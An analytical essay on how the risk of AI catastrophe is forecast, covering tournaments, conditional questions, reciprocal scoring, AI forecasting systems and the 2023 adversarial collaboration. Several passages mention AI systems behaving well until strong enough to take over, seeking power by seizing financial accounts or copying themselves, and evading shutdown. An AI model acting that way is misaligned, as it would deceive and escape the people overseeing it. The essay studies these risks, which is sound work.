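About one in 4,000 of these disasters would kill a tenth of humanity if α is 0.5, and about one in 16 million would if α is 1. Suppose a statistician estimated α at 0.5 from a record of 20 disasters with at least 50 deaths each. The margin of error would run from about 0.28 to 0.72, so the share of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity could be anywhere between one in 100 and one in 150,000. Even with 20 disasters on record, the tail risk would be uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

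Even this assumes that large and small AI disasters have the same kinds of causes. LEAP's panellists most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone who fears a takeover usually imagines a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and a faulty power-grid update is poor evidence about that risk. An outage could also cause $100 billion of damage without killing anyone.

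Small disasters can change the risk as well as reveal it. Some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Three Mile Island, for example, led to better risk analysis in the nuclear industry. If these panellists are right, a deadly accident in 2029 might be a reason to lower one's estimate for 2050. Forecasters would have to say beforehand whether such an accident would raise or lower their estimates, or they could claim any outcome as support.

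The wording of a question can also exclude the event people care about. In the ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

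The threshold for "catastrophe" matters just as much. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. These experts used a much lower threshold than LEAP, which helps explain why their estimates look far more pessimistic than LEAP's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress.

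Some LEAP questions will give results every year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts will be easy to score, but they are mostly about fraud, and a forecaster could get them all right while knowing nothing about whether people will keep control of AI.

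### Early indicators

Researchers can ask forecasters which events would change their estimate of a large disaster, instead of asking about small disasters in general. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested one way to do this between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewers then asked for events that would shift this probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event on the list had happened. The answers form a tree in which each branch has its own estimated probability of extinction.

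McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact conditions. One is whether, by 2050, AI developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has sought power, for example by taking control of financial accounts or copying itself. Another is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

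Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. The specialists' average estimate of extinction was 17%. Suppose one of them thinks that the $5 million power-seeking incident has an 80% chance of happening if the world is heading for extinction and a 40% chance if it isn't. (These two figures are invented for the example.) If the incident happens, her new estimate is:

(0.80 × 0.17) / (0.80 × 0.17 + 0.40 × 0.83) = 0.136 / 0.468 ≈ 29%

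If 2050 arrives without an incident, she replaces 0.80 and 0.40 with 0.20 and 0.60, and her estimate falls to about 6%. She can raise her estimate after an incident only if she is also willing to lower it when none occurs. Anyone who would treat an incident as proof of danger and its absence as proof that the AI is hiding breaks this rule.

A sceptic can apply the same rule to the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament.

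| | Before | Incident happens | No incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried specialist | 17% | 29% | 6.4% |
| Sceptic | 0.38% | 0.76% | 0.13% |

The two agree completely about what the incident means, and both double the odds they give to extinction. Yet the gap between their probabilities grows from about 17 percentage points to 28. Raising the sceptic to the specialist's original 17% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 54, equivalent to nearly six independent incidents of this strength. Incidents from the same generation of AI systems would not be independent. Early indicators can therefore keep each person's estimate responsive to evidence without bringing the two estimates closer together.

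McCaslin and colleagues also measured which questions were worth asking. They had eight superforecasters estimate how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. A question's value of information depends on both. In the example above, the incident has a 47% chance of happening and would change the specialist's forecast by 12 points, so she should expect to learn a good deal from the question. She should expect to learn almost nothing from a question about an event that would raise her forecast from 17% to 90% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

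By this measure, interview questions that closed by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. But the best interview question, on whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and prompt an ineffective response, scored only 6.34% of the maximum possible, and the best popular question scored 0.28%. Even well-chosen indicators would therefore leave most of the superforecasters' uncertainty unresolved.

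The superforecasters' preferences were sometimes surprising. For example, the power-seeking incident scored 1.59%, slightly less than a question about revenue from deep learning. Superforecasters generally valued questions about concrete harm, while specialists also wanted to know whether anyone had managed to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. These differences may not mean much, because only eight people made forecasts and they did so in a hurry. All the specialists were also very worried and all the superforecasters fairly sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry.

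A more basic weakness is that the updates are themselves predictions. A forecaster who says in 2023 that an incident would double her estimate may find it less alarming when it happens than she had imagined. The stated updates will remain untested until 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues propose to check whether people changed their minds by as much as they said they would.

Indicators may work better for narrower dangers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if language models acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Testers can check for an ability like that in an afternoon. The indicator is also a cause of the danger, so the experts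 had a definite mechanism to think about. The 1.5% estimate is still hard to check, because even at that rate there would be an 86% chance of no such epidemic in ten years.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. An organiser splits forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict them should be to look for it too.

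The method depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who departs from the others loses the prize. If everybody knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the lazy answers no longer win. The organisers therefore recruit forecasters with strong records and make sure they all know this about one another.

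Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people from an online survey panel forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, another that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be chosen at random.

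| How participants could win | Typical error of the middle forecast (more negative is better) | Typical error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Being accurate | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the average of the group whose winners were chosen by lot. People's middle forecasts were as accurate when they had an incentive to predict superforecasters' answers as when they had an incentive to predict reality, and both groups were clearly more accurate than people with no incentive. When participants also had to give a range of possible values, those predicting superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse than those predicting reality.

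This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts of catastrophe, because the questions were easy to research. Anyone could look up the current oil price, and both the superforecasters' forecasts and the eventual price were likely to be near it. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no current figure to start from. Hadshar also notes that people who do well under reciprocal scoring tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but that it is unclear whether this holds at long range.

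A second study came closer to the hard case. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order, would save from COVID-19. Nobody could observe the answers, since the policies were hypothetical. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

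They also forecast the number of deaths without any new policy, which could be checked against reported deaths. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Two teams of excellent forecasters could agree closely about policies and still underestimate the epidemic, so their agreement does not show that they were right.

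A little algebra shows why the method can't catch an error of this kind. Call the true value θ. Suppose every forecaster's private estimate equals θ + b + εᵢ, where b is an error they all share and εᵢ is forecaster i's own error. Her distance from the average of the others is:

(θ + b + εᵢ) − (θ + b + ε̄) = εᵢ − ε̄

where ε̄ is the average of the others' own errors. The shared error b has disappeared, so no forecaster gains or loses anything because of it. Adding more people makes the average steadier, but steadier around the wrong value. Karger and colleagues prove that their method rewards honesty in a model where b is zero.

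They discuss forecasters who know something the other team doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article, and their answer is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for facts, but the disagreement about AI catastrophe is mostly about arguments that everybody has already read. A forecaster who finds one of these arguments convincing and puts the risk at 20%, but expects the other team to say 0.4%, will win more by also saying 0.4%.

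After the COVID-19 exercise, 12 of the 19 participants who answered a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. This is reassuring, but forecasters who are unsure about a policy have less reason to hide their beliefs than those who hold an unpopular view about human extinction.

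Participants can also agree because they have read the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes this point about the COVID-19 policies. If one study of lockdowns is clearly the best, both teams will find it and repeat its results. For AI, the tournament's own medians are now such a shared source. Anyone who has to guess what a panel of superforecasters thinks about AI extinction can look up 0.38%. A second tournament with a similar figure would seem to confirm the first without adding any evidence.

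Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misread. In LEAP's first report, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if she expects that share of her colleagues to exaggerate it.

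### AI forecasters

AI systems can now do the forecasting that Philip Tetlock's superforecasters did in the 2010s. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions that are still open when they answer. In October 2025 superforecasters were still modestly ahead, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 AI systems likely reached parity, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the startup Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had also drawn level.

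Such a system is usually an ordinary language model with a program around it. Cassi's breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning before it gives a number. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one company's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%. The three forecasts are close, but as with the two COVID-19 teams, nobody can yet say whether they are correct.

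Open questions avoid a problem that affects tests on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a model may have seen the answer to a past question in its training data or search results, and so only appear to predict it. The paper also warns that a good score on a forecasting benchmark may not carry over to other forecasting.

That warning is worth taking seriously here because systems can copy market prices on some ForecastBench questions. About half of the benchmark's categories use public data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the systems can see the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that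 442 entries scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none clearly beat it. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either, so a system could match them on these questions by copying, but no comparably trustworthy price exists for AI catastrophe.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve forecasts. These objections to the comparison are fair, but they matter less here, because AI systems slightly worse than the best human teams would still be far better forecasters than most people who state a p(doom).

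### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute applied such models to catastrophic risk. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that updates weekly. It uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model does its own research, and the headline figure is the median of their four forecasts.

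AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. For smaller harms, it adds up the damage from AI-related incidents, including human-made epidemics and cyberattacks. The total can reach a given threshold through deaths, illness or financial losses. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, so one death counts the same as $2.2 million. A model can therefore give that threshold a high probability without forecasting many deaths.

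The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with those of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June without assuming slow or rapid progress.

| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

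For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore add up to 12%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. So three of the models were fairly close together, and all three were well above Opus 5. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts, because only two companies made all four models and the models probably learned from much of the same text.

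Good scores on ordinary questions don't show that any of these figures is accurate. A model could do very well on ForecastBench while overstating every risk below 1%, because detecting that error takes roughly a thousand questions about rare events. AI systems could make such a test practical, since a model can answer a thousand questions without fatigue.

Conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") are harder for the models. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. AIRO relies on this skill to estimate how the risk would change if AI improves faster than expected. Assuming faster improvement over the next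 six months raised the models' forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Governments are more likely to impose strict rules on AI when it already looks dangerous, so strict rules could be correlated with higher risk even if they reduce it. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Researchers can't do this in the real world, and Freeciv has no counterpart to a new kind of intelligence, but the game should show whether models can tell causation from correlation.

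AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI, as humans have. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI had solved one by the end of September. If AIRO's models still underestimate the pace of progress, their catastrophe figures are probably too low by their own reasoning, though the factor of 1.42 suggests that slightly faster progress than expected would not change the figures much.

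### Echoes of human estimates

The models may also be repeating what people have already said. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches and lists the main sources it used. A search for the probability of AI catastrophe will turn up the tournament's medians, LEAP's surveys and lists of famous people's p(doom) figures. Some of the results will be wrong. For example, the institute wrongly describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction in its launch post for AIRO.

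The models' 6% for 2050 is three times the experts' 2%, so the models are not simply copying LEAP's headline figures. But 6% is close to the 5% that the same experts gave for a world of rapid progress, and the models' 12.3% for 2100 is close to the experts' 10%. The models may have reached these figures by reasoning that progress will be rapid, or they may have found the experts' answers and adjusted them a little. The published medians are consistent with either explanation.

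An experiment could test how much AIRO's figure depends on published estimates. Researchers could hide all published estimates from one set of models, show a second set the real ones, and show a third set false ones ten times as high. If the third set's forecasts rose several-fold, most of AIRO's figure would be an average of other people's opinions. The figure would still have some use, but it could no longer count as separate evidence alongside LEAP.

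*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used a similar approach on less extreme risks. It adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Language models played all the experts, each with a different professional background, and another model wrote the summaries. To test the panels, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity test, showed the panel the other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. The two leading models they used were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

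When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation on two of the three tests fell below zero, so the panels' earlier estimates had relied on information about the systems and not just on patterns in the numbers. When one panel's estimates of ransomware risk differed consistently from human experts', Lorenz and Fritz used the panel's written reasons to trace the gap to an ambiguous question, reworded it and got consistent answers. Researchers cannot examine Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate in this way.

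The panels were least reliable on the kinds of forecasts that matter most for estimating the probability of catastrophe. They differed most from human experts on long-range forecasts and open-ended quantities. Their ranges for the hidden scores contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. On one test, they made their largest error when they had to extrapolate to a hidden system that was better than any they had seen.

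## Whether numbers expose disagreement

People can learn what a speaker believes from a stated probability even if nobody can score it. Defenders of p(doom) figures often rely on this argument, because people who use only words can think they agree when they don't. There is strong evidence that stating numbers reveals disagreements, mixed evidence that it helps people find the source, and weak evidence that it brings them closer together.

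### What words hide

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies considered whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year, and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

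These people had worked on the text together and believed they agreed, but their answers to a question about odds showed that they did not. No invasion came in 1951. That outcome was four times as likely if the chance of invasion was 20% as if it was 80%, but the estimate gave no odds to grade.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar misunderstanding before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said it had "a fair chance", by which the report's author meant "not too good". Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable.

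Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points. He had first tried 11 phrases but decided that the distinctions were too sharp for the evidence analysts had. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", still thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and he never got the agencies to adopt the chart. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's CIA survey, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

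Kent also wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe could happen, but has no idea how likely it is, could follow his rule by calling it "possible" and giving no probability.

### "A high risk" of takeover

In November 2026, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Paul Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling events as humans do today, with a person as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. The warning gave a reasonably clear event and a deadline, but no probability.

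His other remarks did not include one. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If cancer killed a quarter of the people AI did not kill, AI would be the most likely cause of death once it killed more than 20% of people. Yet Wells summed up the lecture as a warning that AI "will probably kill most of us", which suggests a probability above 50%.

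In September, Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. He later called the risk "high", but nobody could tell from the change in wording whether he had become more worried.

Within days, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*. On a podcast, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*.

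A listener who heard only "high risk" could have guessed 5% or 90%, but these numbers show that he meant roughly even odds. They also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the risk is 10% in the first year and 50% over three years, then after a safe first year the chance of a takeover in the next two is 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90), or about 25% a year.

The one-year figures also help a critic see where to object. If a takeover requires a system that could overthrow the government, and both figures assume the same conditions, he gives such a system about a 30% chance of taking over within the year (0.10 ÷ 0.33). An engineer might accept his one-in-three figure but argue that people would keep control in nearly all of those cases.

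The three-year figure also came with a condition that he had left out of his opening sentence. The condition makes his view clearer but harder to test. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, he could say that the companies took proactive steps, and critics would have to argue about which steps count.

### How much precision a number can carry

Some people object that such numbers add no information to a hunch. Friedman and colleagues tested a version of this objection with 888,328 forecasts from Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made these forecasts on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. Everyone included had made at least 25 forecasts in a year.

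The researchers rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and checked how much less accurate they became. For example, to imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, they divided the scale into three equal ranges and replaced each forecast with the middle of its range, so 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. They recalculated the Brier scores for each question. If rounding raised a group's score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted this as a 25% loss of accuracy.

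| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters: mean loss | All forecasters: median loss | Superforecasters: mean loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal ranges | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal ranges | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The largest losses look dramatic partly because superforecasters' scores were often close to zero. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. With only two ranges, her 2% becomes 25% and her score rises to 0.0625, about 156 times as high. The medians are a better guide to a typical question, and they still show substantial losses.

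So the forecasters' numbers contained information that a crude vocabulary would have lost, but for most forecasters a well-defined vocabulary would have kept nearly all of it. Rounding to the seven phrases that US intelligence analysts now use, each with a fixed range, made forecasts only 0.7% less accurate on average across all forecasters. The real loss from using words is probably larger, because this calculation assumes that everyone reads a phrase the same way, and Kent's colleagues did not.

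The results for low probabilities are less encouraging for p(doom). Rounding to seven equal ranges turns every forecast between 0% and 14% into about 7%. On the median question, this improved accuracy by 0.5% for forecasters as a whole but reduced it by 32.2% for superforecasters. Many p(doom) figures fall in this range, and most of the people who state them have never shown a superforecaster's skill. The study gives no reason to think that 5% from one such person means anything different from 10% from another.

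Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and thinking style hardly affected how finely people could distinguish probabilities, after accounting for forecasting skill. An hour of training in probability helped, as did working in a team. People who had answered more questions did better, although more answers also make small losses in accuracy from rounding easier to detect. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. The forecasters had practised on questions with known answers, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe.

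Forecasts in the study were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how much precision helps over several years. Their results are good evidence against the claim that subjective probabilities about complicated events are meaningless, but they don't justify arguing over whether the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% or 12%.

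Even rough numbers are enough to expose the largest disagreements about AI. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 20%. On Kent's chart, 20% counts as "probably not". The lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", covers roughly 2% to 12%, so the chart has no phrase for 0.1%. Both forecasters could call catastrophe unlikely without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

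### Accountability and structured dispute

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, defends numbers against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. She argues that everybody makes claims about the future anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, claim that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and she asks by how much. Without a figure, a reader can't tell whether they expect a large increase or a trivial one.

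Numbers also let people follow a change of opinion. Hickman's example is a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Forecasters gave this a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In late January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", one of the expressions Kent had tried to ban.

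In another of her examples, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. The other, who gives it 80%, would raise it only to 10.2%. Their updates differ because the attack would surprise the sceptic much more.

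The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the total risk the sceptic started with. To be consistent, the sceptic could move to at most one in 10,000 after the attack. This error supports Hickman's case in a way, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called catastrophe very unlikely and promised to become more concerned.

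Ezra Karger makes a related argument in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Policy debates about AI often assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but participants seldom say how large they think it is. A published set of estimates gives them a starting point. A critic can then say that she is much less worried than the experts and explain what they missed. Karger compares this to the surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that began in the 1960s.

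The comparison works for tracking opinion but not for accountability. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see which economists forecast it correctly. People who state a p(doom) can be held accountable mainly for consistency. Others can ask what changed if someone's figure doubles, or point out figures that contradict one another. Karger also accepts that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and would rather have analysts explain the mechanisms behind a risk.

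Two people who give different probabilities of doom may not actually disagree, since people define doom differently. If they do disagree, knowing exactly where they disagree doesn't show which of them is right. In 2023 Karger, Hickman and their colleagues ran a study that removed the first problem by giving all participants the same definition.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, and the organisers chose people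 they expected to put the risk above 10%.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. All 22 estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

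The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers also asked about less extreme events and a later deadline.

| Event | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
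| Any of several bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The bad outcomes in the last two rows were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The ratio shrinks from 167 to 1.3 as the event is defined more broadly and the deadline moves later. Much of the original gap therefore came from different views about whether AI would kill everyone and how soon things would go wrong. But the groups still disagreed strongly about mass death this century, and in percentage points they were further apart on the death of 60% of humanity than on existential catastrophe.

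Separate questions about the causes of extinction showed more precisely where the two groups disagreed. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through people's misuse of AI, the groups gave 0.5% and 0.03%, a difference of about 17-fold. They disagreed mostly about whether AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, and whether the systems could succeed.

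Numbers can also hide a disagreement. The two groups gave median probabilities of 88% and 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks would need people for a long time, or that AI's physical abilities would lag behind. Karger suspects that the two sides understood the 95% threshold differently. The similar medians concealed the groups' disagreement, much as the phrase "serious possibility" concealed the disagreement about Yugoslavia.

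### Questions that could close the gap

Using an approach similar to the conditional-trees study, the participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's estimates, most of which could happen by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. The most useful question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

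To measure what this question could achieve, Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. These are the forecasts of the middle pair:

| | Chance of the finding | Current risk estimate | Estimate if METR finds these abilities | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Concerned participant | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
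| **Gap in percentage points** | | **22.7** | **30.3** | **19.2** |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance of the finding, so the expected gap after 2030 is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 percentage points

The answer to the best available question would therefore close the gap by only about one point, or roughly 5%, and only if METR did not find the abilities, because the concerned participant would then become slightly less worried. If METR did find them, the gap between these two people would widen.

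Events that dominate public debate about AI would shift the estimates even less. Faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems would not change the median estimate in either group. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median sceptic would move only to 0.12% and the median concerned participant to 20%. AI has since solved some famous problems, but by these forecasts that should have done little to settle the dispute about danger.

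Participants could also interpret the same event in opposite ways. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference, so the disagreement about growth may not explain the gap in their risk forecasts. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause this growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people could get this much out of AI only if they had learned to control it. Without explicit forecasts, people might have kept arguing about growth as if it settled how dangerous AI is.

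Numbers helped to locate the dispute, though the forecasts behind this result are unstable. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the events. Given a shift this large, a gap of one percentage point between two such forecasts means very little.

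### Little movement

The two groups' medians moved about five percentage points closer during the project, and almost all of the movement came from the concerned side. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without joining the project. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also changed their minds very little, and critics had blamed poor discussion. That explanation doesn't fit the 2023 project well, because both sides spent much longer on the subject and could mostly summarise each other's arguments.

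The sceptics may still not have fully taken in the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this argument out. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side was multiplying a chain of probabilities, one for survival and the other for extinction. Karger doubts that more time would have helped, and told Rodriguez that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement.

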